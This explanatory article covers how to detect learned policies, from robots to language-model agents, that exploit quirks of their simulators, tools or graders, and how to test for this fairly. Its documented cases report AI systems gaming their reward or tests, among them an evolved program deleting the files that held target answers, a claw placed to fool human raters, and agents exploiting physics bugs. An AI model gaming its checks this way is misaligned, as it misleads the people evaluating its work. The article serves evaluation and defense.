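# Detecting policies that depend on quirks of their simulator, tools or tests

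## What it means for a policy to depend on its training substrate

A policy is a learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Some policies control robots, and a language model that acts through software tools is also a policy. Every policy learns inside some particular software or hardware, called its *training substrate*. Any substrate has details that the task doesn't need, called *implementation artifacts*, such as a constant in a physics program, the name of a tool, or the folder where a test script looks for an answer. A policy has *substrate dependence* if it scores well because of an artifact and does worse in a different but equally correct version of the same task. This is hard to detect from the score alone, because the score comes from the same software that contains the artifact.

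### An evolved circuit

Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used artificial evolution to design a circuit directly on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the 64 × 64 grid. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock or external timing components, although each cell responds within a few nanoseconds and the tones' periods are about five orders of magnitude longer.

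A genetic algorithm kept a population of 50 candidate configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the chip, scored it on ten half-second bursts of tone, and bred the next generation from the better scorers, with random mutations. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed. A program picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at a constant value, and left it fixed if the score did not drop. The circuit needed only 32 cells, some of which had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these severely degraded the circuit's performance, even though the cell's own function output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected an interaction through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring components, effects that a circuit diagram does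 not show.

Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the old region, its best circuit also scored lower. The losses were modest and evolution repaired them quickly, but each best circuit was fitted to the region where it had been selected. Chips of the same model also differ from one another. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four such chips and measured four frequencies, from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz.

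### The parts of a training substrate

Few policies today come from a genetic algorithm. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, a program returns a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to increase that reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that receives positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of data and train it further to reproduce example answers or actions. Either method can tie a policy to its substrate, because reinforcement learning favors whatever behavior earns reward there, and fine-tuning examples often come from runs inside it.

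A robot policy usually learns in a *simulator*, a program that computes what the robot would sense and how the bodies around it would move. The simulator's *physics engine* computes the motion, and the engine's *contact solver* computes what happens when bodies touch.

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, text in an agreed format that requests an action from the surrounding software, such as opening a file or querying a database. The model finds its available tools in a *tool schema*, which lists their names, arguments and descriptions. The *agent harness* is the program that presents the tools, runs the calls, manages the model's context and determines when to stop. As Anthropic points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the harness together.

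Finally, a *grader* determines whether an attempt succeeded. It may be a set of software tests, a scripted check on where an object ended up, or another model. Graders can also have quirks. For example, Anthropic describes a coding task that asks for a script without giving a file path, while the tests look for the script at one particular path. A competent agent can fail this task by saving the script somewhere else, and a model trained against the grader can learn which path the tests expect.

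### The definition

Take a task and the set of all implementations that count as that task. Write S(π, i) for the rate at which policy π succeeds in implementation i, and let i₀ be the implementation in which π learned. Let *a* be an artifact of i₀: the task does not require it, and at least one other member of the set could lack it. Then measure

D = S(π, i₀) − S(π, i₀ without *a*).

The policy depends on *a* if D is above zero and removing *a* itself causes the drop in performance. Removing *a* carelessly can also make the task harder for every agent, so a tester rules this out by also running a reference agent that cannot have learned to use *a*.

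*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues) uses a similar notation, J(θ, ξ), for the expected return of a policy with parameters θ in an environment with parameters ξ, such as masses, friction coefficients and time delays. The definition here has to cover more than ξ, because many artifacts are not physical quantities that anyone would think to list.

D compares one policy with itself, so it cannot be inferred from a comparison between two policies. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that appeared to beat an older one on a database task. The newer model habitually added LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a query returns, and this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. That alone does not show that the newer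 model depended on the defect. Because it had already been avoiding the defect, its score may have stayed the same while the older model's rose, in which case the newer model's D would be about zero.

D can also be negative, as when an artifact lowers the policy's score. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, studied a robot model, LingBot-VA, that puts a can into a basket in simulation. The physics engine, PhysX, sometimes reported that the can and the basket wall overlapped by about two centimetres when they were not touching, and its solver then threw the can out at several metres per second. The cause was a fixed threshold in the engine's collision detection. With a smaller threshold, the model succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, against 89 before. A tester who expects every artifact to raise the policy's score will misread a result like this.

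A tester who runs the policy on another implementation j, instead of removing a single artifact, measures a *transfer gap*, S(π, i₀) − S(π, j). This gap combines the effects of every difference between the two implementations. Thompson's 7% is a transfer gap. The new region of the chip had its own delays and capacitances throughout, and the 7% alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Jakobi's distinction

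Nick Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997) makes much the same distinction for simulated robots. Jakobi called the real interactions between robot and environment that a simulation models, such as how wheel speeds respond to motor signals, the *base set*. The simulation must also run as a complete world, so its builder fills the gaps with arbitrary values and processes, which Jakobi called the *implementation aspects*.

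Simulator quirks can be subtle. Suppose a real sensor returns some value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The simulator's builder may spread the values over that whole range or always return 7. The range comes from the real robot, but the distribution of values within it comes from the simulator's code, unless the builder has matched the real pattern.

Jakobi set two requirements for a controller that is to work outside its simulation. It must use only the base set, the features that the simulation shares with the world, because the simulation's other features may not exist there. It must also tolerate variation in the base set, because no simulation models even the shared features exactly. He argued that a controller meeting both requirements will work in the world, however crude the simulation.

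To enforce them, he randomly varied the implementation aspects between trials, widely enough that no controller could score reliably by using them, and varied the base set by smaller amounts. Noise that is present in every trial does not stop controllers from relying on it. In earlier experiments, he and his colleagues had added more noise to a simulation than the real robot had, and controllers evolved to use the extra noise, scored well, and failed on the robot.

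Jakobi compared simulators with the physical world. Language-model agents often have no such reference, because there is no single true file-editing tool that the training tool copies. The definition therefore uses the set of correct implementations instead. Features shared by all of them correspond to Jakobi's base set, and features found in only some are candidate artifacts.

### Four kinds of artifact

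*Dynamics* artifacts occur in the rules that govern how the simulated world moves. Dharna and colleagues describe a hide-and-seek experiment that Baker and colleagues built in the physics engine MuJoCo. The hiding team learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. This trick would fail in any sound implementation of hide-and-seek, where ramps cannot pass through walls.

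*Interface* artifacts arise in whatever passes observations to the policy and its actions to the task. In early experiments with a StarCraft II benchmark, rewards rose and the researchers thought their agents were learning to fight. When they watched the games, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player, which was fairly competent, then took control and did the fighting.

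Dharna and colleagues illustrate a *grader* artifact with an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who tried to evolve a circuit that oscillated at 25 kHz. One circuit earned a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit had become a radio receiver that used the circuit board's tracks as an aerial and amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. The scoring program sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, during which the signal looked steady enough. A grader that sampled for longer would probably have rejected the circuit.

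*Numerics and timing* artifacts come from how a machine carries out a calculation. Reinforcement learning for language models commonly uses one program to generate answers and another to compute the training update. Both programs load the same parameters, but they may round at different points or add numbers in a different order, which changes the result in floating-point arithmetic. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they therefore assign different probabilities to the same token. The problem is worse in models that route each token to a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny difference can change the route. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) adds that the mismatch can make training collapse.

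A policy can depend on the numerical details of the program that trained it. Parameters tuned under that program may not be the best ones for the program that serves the model, and *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) calls the resulting loss a deployment gap. This dependence is easy to overlook because it isn't an exploit and produces no trick that one could see on video.

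### What the definition leaves out

Other faults can produce the same disappointing score. In idealised form they leave different patterns:

| Condition | Lack of skill | Memorised instances | Badly stated goal | Substrate dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original implementation, familiar instances | low | high | high | high |
| Original implementation, new instances | low | low | high | high |
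| Artifact removed, familiar instances | low | high | high | low |

An unskilled policy rarely succeeds, so its score cannot fall much, but a low score does not prove that a policy lacks skill. Zhou and colleagues examined 22 starting positions from which the scripted demonstration supplied with RoboTwin, the benchmark with the can and the basket, failed. In 16 of these cases, the physics engine had thrown the can out of the basket. When the researchers limited the speed at which the engine pushes overlapping bodies apart, 13 of the 16 succeeded.

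Memorisation ties a policy to particular cases, such as the exact position of a cup or the answer to a known programming exercise. Testing the policy on new cases in the original software exposes this. The table oversimplifies here, because a robot that has memorised a fixed sequence of motor commands will often fail under changed physics as well. A tester therefore needs new cases in both the original and the changed implementations.

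A badly stated goal is the easiest of the three to confuse with substrate dependence. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained on the game's score learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. Rewriting CoastRunners in new code with the same course and points would reward the same circling, because the fault lies in the goal the designers set.

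The StarCraft benchmark had both a flawed reward and a loophole specific to its implementation. Its designers rewarded damage to the enemy's shields, so agents let the shields regenerate and damaged them again. This would work in any faithful version with the same reward. Agents also ran out of the controlled area, which worked only because of how the training software handled the boundary. Dharna and colleagues call the border between the two categories fuzzy. They would have classed running away as a reward flaw if the designers had fixed it with a penalty. The definition used here is more consistent because it depends on whether another correct implementation would lack the loophole, regardless of how the designers later closed it.

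### A friction value that is true somewhere

Suppose a company trains a robot to push crates across its own factory floor. Engineers measure the floor's friction coefficient as 0.42 and enter it in the simulator. The policy works well at 0.42 and fails at 0.6. Does the policy depend on its training substrate?

Whether a policy depends on its simulator is relative to the task. Suppose a policy trained in a simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.42 can push crates there but fails at 0.6. If the task is to push crates on one particular floor with a coefficient of 0.42, the failure does not count, because a simulator set to 0.6 implements a different task. If the task is to push crates in any of a company's warehouses, and some of their floors have a coefficient of 0.6, the same policy is dependent, because it relies on a friction value that is an artifact of its simulator.

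This seems to allow any failure to be excused by narrowing the task. Thompson's circuit is flawless if the task is defined as "tell these tones apart in this corner of this chip". He took roughly that view of temperature. The circuit worked across the roughly 10°C-wide range in which it had evolved but faltered at 23.5°C and 43.0°C, and he thought one could not reasonably expect more.

He was stricter about the silicon. He planned to score each future circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, which Whitley and colleagues describe as a controlled "operational envelope". This envelope lists the implementations that count. Testers can guard against abuse by writing the list before the test, based on the conditions in which people will use the policy. Even for the single factory floor, the list should include a range of friction values, because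 floors wear, get wet and receive new coatings. A policy that works at 0.42 but fails at 0.45 is not ready for that floor.

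## How training finds flaws, and how to list the suspects

Training compares many versions of a policy and keeps those that score higher. A version can score higher because it does the task better or because an error in the environment favors it. Training selects only on the score, so it keeps both kinds. Koos and colleagues hypothesised that the solutions that score best in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator models poorly, as Muratore and colleagues report in their review of randomised simulators.

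### The simulation optimisation bias

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) gives a formula for this effect. Suppose a developer does not know the exact masses, friction coefficients and delays of a real robot, so draws n simulators at random from a range of plausible ones. As before, J(θ, ξ) is the expected return of a policy with parameters θ in simulator ξ. J(θ) is the policy's average return over the whole range, and Ĵₙ(θ) is its average over the n simulators drawn, which is the only one of these two averages that training can use.

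For a policy chosen in advance, Ĵₙ(θ) is an unbiased estimate, so E[Ĵₙ(θ)] = J(θ). But training picks the policy with the highest Ĵₙ, and in every draw that highest value is at least as large as any given policy's:

max Ĵₙ ≥ Ĵₙ(θ) for every θ.

Taking expectations of both sides gives E[max Ĵₙ] ≥ J(θ) for every θ, including the truly best one. Therefore

b = E[max Ĵₙ] − max J ≥ 0.

This b is the *simulation optimisation bias*. It is zero only if the truly best policy also scores highest in practically every draw. The winner's true value cannot exceed max J, so on average it is at least b below the winner's training score.

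Suppose 100 policies all have a true value of 0, and a simulator scores each one with an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each policy has an expected score of 0, but the highest of the 100 scores averages about 2.5. In a second simulator with fresh errors, the winner's expected score is 0, so the developer measures an average transfer gap of about 2.5. The gap grows slowly with the number of policies, from about 1.5 with 10 policies to 3.2 with 1,000 and 3.9 with 10,000.

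Real errors are rarely independent. If a simulator errs in the same direction for every policy, all the scores shift together and the errors have less effect on which policy wins. If any two policies' errors have correlation ρ, the winner's average error in the example becomes 2.5 × √(1 − ρ), which is 1.25 when ρ is 0.75.

Correlated errors between simulators are more dangerous. If the simulators' errors are independent of one another, averaging over 25 simulators cuts the winner's excess from 2.5 to 0.5. But if half the variance of each policy's error comes from code that all the simulators share, such as the contact solver, averaging cannot remove that half. The excess then stays above 1.7 however many simulators the developer uses.

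The bias b leaves out this shared part, because a flaw common to every simulator in the range is already part of J. The same three researchers acknowledge a closely related limit in a shorter paper, *Assessing Transferability in Reinforcement Learning from Randomized Simulations*. Their method assumes that all the simulators come from one distribution. Switching to another physics engine breaks this assumption, because engines process parameters such as friction coefficients differently.

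### Estimating the bias from several simulators

Nobody can compute the bias b directly, because that would require knowing the best possible policy. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate the *optimality gap*, which is how far a candidate policy falls short of the best one. On a fresh set of n simulators, the estimated gap is max Ĵₙ minus the candidate's Ĵₙ. Its expected value equals the true gap plus b. The true gap cannot be negative, so a small expected value means b is small.

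The SPOTA algorithm first trains a candidate policy on one set of sampled simulators. It then draws several new sets and trains a copy of the candidate further on each. It runs the candidate and each copy in every simulator from that copy's set, with the same starting states and sensor noise for both, and records how much better the copy scores. A large gap means that fitting a policy to one particular set of simulators raises its score on that set considerably, so the candidate's score on its own set is probably inflated by a similar amount.

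Training can get stuck, so a rival sometimes loses to the candidate even on the simulators the rival was trained on. SPOTA then substitutes a better rival's result or, if there is none, counts the lead as zero. It resamples the recorded leads many times to get an upper confidence bound on their average. If the bound is below a chosen threshold, training stops. Otherwise the process repeats with more simulators, which helps because the expected winning score falls or stays level as simulators are added.

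The drawback is that most of the simulated experience goes to rivals that nobody will deploy. A developer who used it all on the candidate would probably get a more robust policy, but would have no estimate of the gap.

### Three documented cases

The formula treats errors as random noise. In practice, a policy often finds one specific flaw and uses it again and again.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play the hide-and-seek game mentioned earlier. Agents could push themselves around, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. The hiders earned +1 while no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena. The researchers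 expected this to be the last stage.

After about 380 million games, the seekers began to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" exploited a flaw in the movement action, which applied a force to an agent whether or not it was on the ground. An agent that gripped the box beneath it could therefore push itself and the box together. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* presented this as an innovative use of tools. It is also an implementation artifact, because another correct version of the game could let agents push only when they touch the ground.

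The hiders' trick of pushing ramps out through the walls came instead from how the physics engine, MuJoCo, handled contact. Evidently the simulator did not always stop ramps from passing through walls, although Quanta Magazine described it as preventing impossibilities such as agents walking through them.

Baker and colleagues recognised new strategies largely by watching games. Box movement rose only slightly when surfing began, so their statistics did little to reveal it. Reward was also a poor guide, since the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock every box, probably because small teams ran out of time to lock them all.

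The second case comes from Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms and moves to a new level after completing them all. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained players with an *evolution strategy*. In each round it made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, scored each in one game, and moved the network towards the best 50. One trained network finished the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly 1 million, but the game did not advance to the next level. The researchers found this by watching the network play and could not explain why it happened.

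The network triggered the bug in only 8 of its 30 evaluation games. Its mean score was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050, while the networks from two other training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. A standard deviation that much larger than the mean was a clue in itself, because a few enormous scores must have produced most of the average.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found a Q\*bert player that jumped off the platforms to lure an enemy into following it. The jump cost the player a life but earned enough points for a new one, and the player repeated the cycle indefinitely. Like the boat circling in CoastRunners, this trick follows from the game's scoring rules and would work in any faithful copy. The trick with the blinking platforms would not work in a copy without the bug.

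Pham (2026), in *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects*, trained a simulated robot arm on four versions of each of nine objects with moving parts, such as a laptop, a suitcase and a cabinet with a drawer. Human designers specified one version, two came from methods based on a vision-language model's estimates, and the fourth came from Pham's own method, which also checks its estimates in a simulator. Average success ranged from 11% to 98%, but on the cabinet the policies reached 100% with all four versions.

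Three of the four drawers were faulty. One resisted motion, and a separate pretrained policy could not close it fully. The other two faulty drawers closed but then oscillated. The trained policies succeeded anyway by pushing repeatedly. Pham inspected attempts by hand on every task. The success rate alone would not have suggested a problem with the cabinet.

This is weaker evidence of substrate dependence than the other two cases, because Pham did not run these policies on a drawer with correct physics, where repeated pushing might work just as well. The experiment does show that a policy can succeed every time even when the physics is badly wrong.

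### Listing the suspects

A suspect is any detail of the simulator, tools or tests used in training that might be raising the score. For each suspect, it helps to write down the detail, the behavior that would use it, and what another correct implementation could do instead. The tester can use the last item to decide what to build later.

| Detail | Behavior that would use it | Correct alternative |
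|---|---|---|
| Agents can push themselves while off the ground | Riding a box across the arena | Pushing works only on the ground |
| Ramps can pass through walls at some angles | Pushing ramps into corners | Walls stop ramps at every angle |
| The game sometimes stays on a finished level | Jumping about while the platforms blink | The next level starts |
| A drawer springs back after contact | Pushing again and again | The drawer stays shut |

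**Reading the code** needs no trained policy, so it can start before training does. The most useful places to check are those where the programmer took a shortcut: rules that end an episode, limits that clip values, contact settings, the time step, routines that repair errors, and scoring.

A learned behavior can depend on the rule that ends an episode. Simulated walking robots usually restart when the torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues report that when Batra and colleagues removed this rule, the robot immediately fell over and learned to slide along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. Reward clipping can also change which behaviors a policy learns. Developers sometimes clip game rewards during training so that large and small rewards count the same. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not, and their best Space Invaders player learned to hit the valuable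 mother ship every time it appeared.

A simulator's time steps and repair routines often combine to create a flaw that a policy can exploit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, describes a soft-robot simulator that took longer time steps for bodies made of fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the engine pushed them back out, and these pushes moved the robots across the floor.

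The tester should check whether the scoring code counts any starting state as a success. Pham checked for objects that began an episode already solved, which can happen when joint limits are wrong. For a language-model agent, the tester should also read the harness and tool code to find out when a run ends, how the harness shortens long outputs, how it handles a malformed tool call, and which files the grader reads.

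The list of suspects can get long. For robots that handle objects, friction and contact models belong near the top, because the review by Muratore and colleagues identifies them as the decisive differences between physics engines for manipulation.

Reading code misses flaws that come from how parts of the code interact. In hide-and-seek, pushing and grabbing each looked reasonable, but together they allowed surfing. Reading also fails where there is no code, as with the physical effects in Thompson's chip.

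**Watching the highest-scoring episodes can reveal exploits that work only sometimes.** Averages and random samples can hide them. A tester who picked three of the 30 Q\*bert games at random would have had a 38% chance of missing the bug. Sorting the games by score would have put a game with the bug at the top of the list.

Watching a policy act won't reveal exploits that can't be seen, such as reliance on one program's rounding errors. What is visible can also mislead. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged from video whether a robot claw had grasped an object. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to hold it. A second camera angle would have exposed this.

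**Quantities that physics should conserve are worth checking.** In a closed system, mechanical energy should not rise by more than the work the motors do. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes swimming creatures, evolved by Karl Sims, that would have failed this check. Their simulator computed motion with a simple method that accumulated errors when bodies moved fast. The creatures gained speed from these errors by twitching small body parts quickly.

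Pham's tests of objects at rest are easy to add. With no force applied, an object should not move more than a millimetre or turn more than 0.01 radians after it has settled. A joint fails if it swings by more than about 0.05 radians and reverses direction at least three times. Pham also adds up how deeply an object's parts overlap, since deep overlaps cause large corrective forces. Games and software tasks have equivalent tests, such as checking that an attempt does not change the files that hold the correct answers.

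These checks miss faults that appear only in use. All nine human-designed objects passed Pham's joint test at rest, including the cabinet whose drawer later resisted being pushed. Conservation checks also raise false alarms where a designer simplified the physics on purpose. The hide-and-seek agents were spheres moved by a force applied directly to them, so a strict momentum check would flag ordinary walking as well as surfing.

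**Comparing the score curve with human ratings can help find flaws.** People can rate a sample of episodes from several points in training without knowing the scores. If the score keeps rising after the ratings level off, the episodes from that period are worth inspecting. The StarCraft agents that fled the battlefield would have shown this pattern. A sudden jump in the score is another warning sign. In one program-repair experiment in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, many perfect scores appeared at once after one evolved program deleted the files containing the target answers.

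The comparison misses exploits that barely change the score, as in hide-and-seek, where each team's reward also depended on how well its opponents played. People can also mistake good play for a fault. When AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake, but the move was legal in any implementation of Go and helped win the game. Odd behavior therefore belongs on the list only when the tester can name a detail of the software that might explain it.

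## Designing a fair comparison

Suppose a tester repairs the hide-and-seek game so that ramps can no longer pass through walls, and the hiders then win less often. The hiders may have depended on the flaw, but the repair may also have broken the grab action or made ramps harder to push, which would make any hiders do worse. The win rate would fall in each case, so the tester has to check separately that the repaired game is still the same task and no harder.

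### Replaying successful actions

The easiest check compares the environments without involving the policy. The tester records action sequences that succeed in the original environment, replays them in the changed one from the same starting state, and compares the end states. For a language-model agent, the actions are tool calls and the end state is the resulting contents of the files or database. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) recommends replay error as a quick measure of how far a simulator differs from a real environment.

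*SceneRig* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds simulated scenes from single photographs, and it includes a check of this kind. The check uses 25 successful demonstrations, five for each of five tasks, in which a person steered a two-armed robot. Simulated robots replayed the recorded joint positions and gripper commands in scenes rebuilt by two methods. The motor and physics settings were the same for both, so any difference in outcome came from the scenes.

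A replay can also fail because of a slight error in an object's starting position. *R2S-Eval* (2026) warns that such an error changes the moment of contact, so a sequence that worked on the real robot fails in simulation. Its procedure therefore allows up to eight attempts, shifting the object by up to a centimetre in each direction and turning it at random. One success in eight shows that the actions can work, but not that the task is as easy as before. A tester who wants to compare difficulty should report how often the first attempt succeeded.

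The recordings must also avoid the suspect detail, because a replay that relies on it, such as one of hiders pushing a ramp through a wall, ought to fail in the repaired game.

Software engineers call a similar method *differential testing*. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes giving the same machine-generated C program to several compilers and looking for bugs wherever the results differ, so nobody has to work out the right answer for each test. However, two compilers can disagree and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices open. McKeeman's group reran each program that produced a disagreement, with checks inside the arithmetic operations, and discarded the test if the program had broken the language's rules. They also printed only a few digits of each floating-point number, to ignore rounding differences. Someone comparing two simulators likewise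 has to write down what the task leaves open and how much numerical difference is acceptable.

In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) used coding agents to translate five training environments into faster code. They tested single components first, then interactions between components, and then 100 full episodes with the same random seeds and actions in both versions. Every output had to match exactly for the games, and to within 0.001 at every step for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

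On HalfCheetah, the coding agent failed to produce a working translation in 42 attempts when it had only full-episode tests, because it could not trace a bad episode back to an error such as a wrong sign in one force. With component tests as well, it needed five attempts. A tester should therefore begin with component tests, such as one falling box or one tool call.

Karten and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect match on replays leaves some states untested, because a strong policy reaches states that random actions and weak policies never visit. The recordings should therefore include some of the trained policy's own successes, from episodes in which it did not use the suspect detail.

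### Wiring errors that look like dependence

A robot policy outputs a list of unlabeled numbers, and the surrounding program has to send each one to the right joint. Isaac Lab's *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer*, a guide for users of NVIDIA's robot-training software, explains how to move a policy from the PhysX physics engine to Newton. The two engines may list the same robot's joints in different orders, so a script rearranges the policy's observations and actions using a file that names every joint in both orders. The developers have tested this method on only three robots. A newer version from Isaac Lab covers transfer in both directions and describes joint order as the main challenge.

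Programs can list a robot's joints in different orders because the joints form a tree. NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases* describes one program that follows each limb to its end before starting the next, and another that lists all the joints nearest the body before moving outwards.

*Towards Effective Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer via Sim-to-Sim Transfer on Quadruped Robots* describes the same problem with ANYmal-C, a four-legged robot with three joints per leg. Isaac Sim groups the twelve joints by type, and MuJoCo groups them by leg. If both programs list the legs in the same order and the tester forgets to rearrange the commands, only the first and last commands reach the right joints. The second command, meant for the second leg's sideways hip joint, swings the first leg's thigh instead. The robot would probably fall over at once, and a tester who looked only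 at the score would mistake the failure for extreme dependence on PhysX.

Several other conventions can cause the same kind of false alarm:

- **Units and signs.** One program may use degrees and the other radians. In the ANYmal-C experiment, the two simulators reported vertical contact forces with opposite signs.
- **Action scaling.** *UniLab* (2026), which describes a system for training robots in two physics engines, multiplies each action of one four-legged robot by 0.25 and adds it to the joint's default angle. A copy without this factor would make every movement four times as large.
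- **Control rate.** A policy that sends 50 commands a second to a simulator running at 200 steps a second has each command held for four steps. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that changing the control rate, or how many past observations the policy receives, changes the system under evaluation.
- **Gains.** These numbers set how strongly a motor pushes towards its target position and how strongly it resists motion.

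Gains are the hardest to match, because the same number can produce different motion in different engines. The ANYmal-C policy was trained with a stiffness of 40, but the robot was catastrophically unstable in MuJoCo until the experimenters raised the stiffness to 100. They also had to smooth the policy's commands by mixing 20% of each new command with 80% of the previous one. At 50 commands a second, the smoothed command takes a tenth of a second to cover two thirds of a sudden change. The robot walked in MuJoCo with this filter, which was not part of the original policy. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the policy alone failed because it depended on quirks of its training simulator or because the motors were badly matched.

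A tester can avoid this ambiguity by matching the motors before loading the policy. They command one joint to move by a small angle in both engines, adjust the gains until the two motions agree, and then keep the gains fixed. Moving the joints one at a time also reveals any mistake in the joint order within minutes.

### Reference agents and newly trained policies

A reference agent should do about equally well in both versions if the copy is fair. For a robot, the reference agent can be a scripted controller. For a language model trained in a particular harness, it is usually the same model before that training. If the tester has only renamed tools, an automatic validator can also confirm that each new call does what the old one did.

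The reference agent must not have learned the suspect detail by another route. An engineer who tuned a scripted controller in the original simulator may have fitted it to the same flaw, and a base model may have seen a popular tool many times in its pretraining data. In either case, the reference will also do worse when that detail changes, and the comparison will understate the trained model's dependence on it. The reference must also succeed often enough in the original that its score would drop measurably if the copy were harder. A 2% success rate is too low for this.

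The reference agent has to connect to the simulator through the same code as the trained policy. A walking controller written in MuJoCo's own joint order would work in MuJoCo even if that code sent every command from the trained policy to the wrong joint.

Training a new policy from scratch in the changed version tests whether the task can be solved there. This check matters most when the reference agent is weak. But the new policy learns with whatever joint order it is given, so its success does not show that the joints are connected correctly for the old policy. If training fails, the cause may be poor training settings rather than an impossible task.

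The tester can combine the results for the trained policy π and the reference agent r into a *difference in differences*:

[S(π, i₀) − S(π, j)] − [S(r, i₀) − S(r, j)].

The first bracket is the trained policy's transfer gap. The second estimates how much harder the new implementation j is for an agent that did not learn the artifact.

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) applies this logic to old exams for operators of US nuclear reactors. On one exam from 2020, the base model scored 4.2 points below its average for that reactor type, and the strongest adapted model scored 6.2 points below its own. The drops differ by only 2 points, which suggests the exam was hard. On one from 2015, the base model scored 3.7 points below average but the fine-tuned model scored 10.7 points below, a difference of 7 points. The paper attributes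 the larger drop to fine-tuning data that covered some of that exam's content poorly. The comparison can show that training made a model more sensitive to a change, but finding the reason takes further work.

The calculation assumes that a harder copy would lower both agents' scores by the same number of points. This is doubtful when their original scores are far apart. A fall from 90% to 80% cuts the odds of success from 9:1 to 4:1. The same proportional cut in the odds would take an agent from 40% to about 23%, a fall of 17 points instead of 10. It is safer to choose a reference agent whose original score is close to the trained policy's.

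A policy trained in the new implementation makes a poor reference agent for this calculation. *UniLab* gives results for policies trained in each of two engines and run in both, with 100 episodes per combination. On a shuttle-run task, one policy fell from 100% to 92% when moved to the other engine and the other fell from 97% to 91%, so neither engine was harder for both policies. The difference in differences is 14 points because it adds the second policy's 6-point loss to the first policy's 8-point loss.

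### Implementations that share mistakes

A second implementation can reveal dependence on a flaw only if it lacks that flaw. If ramps can pass through walls in both versions, hiders that rely on this will keep their score, and the test will miss their dependence.

The most obvious reason two simulators share a quirk is that they share code. NVIDIA's *Release notes* for Isaac Sim include settings for running a MuJoCo solver inside Newton, so a move from MuJoCo to Newton may leave much of the contact calculation unchanged. A translation of the original environment is also a poor choice for comparison. Karten and colleagues wanted their new environments to reproduce the originals' outputs, so a successful translation reproduces the original's bugs.

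Programs written separately can also contain the same mistakes. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by running several independently written versions and taking the majority answer. This works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

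Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program that read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out faults that the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases. They counted a failure if a program crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a carefully tested 28th program.

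Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number at about 127 if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

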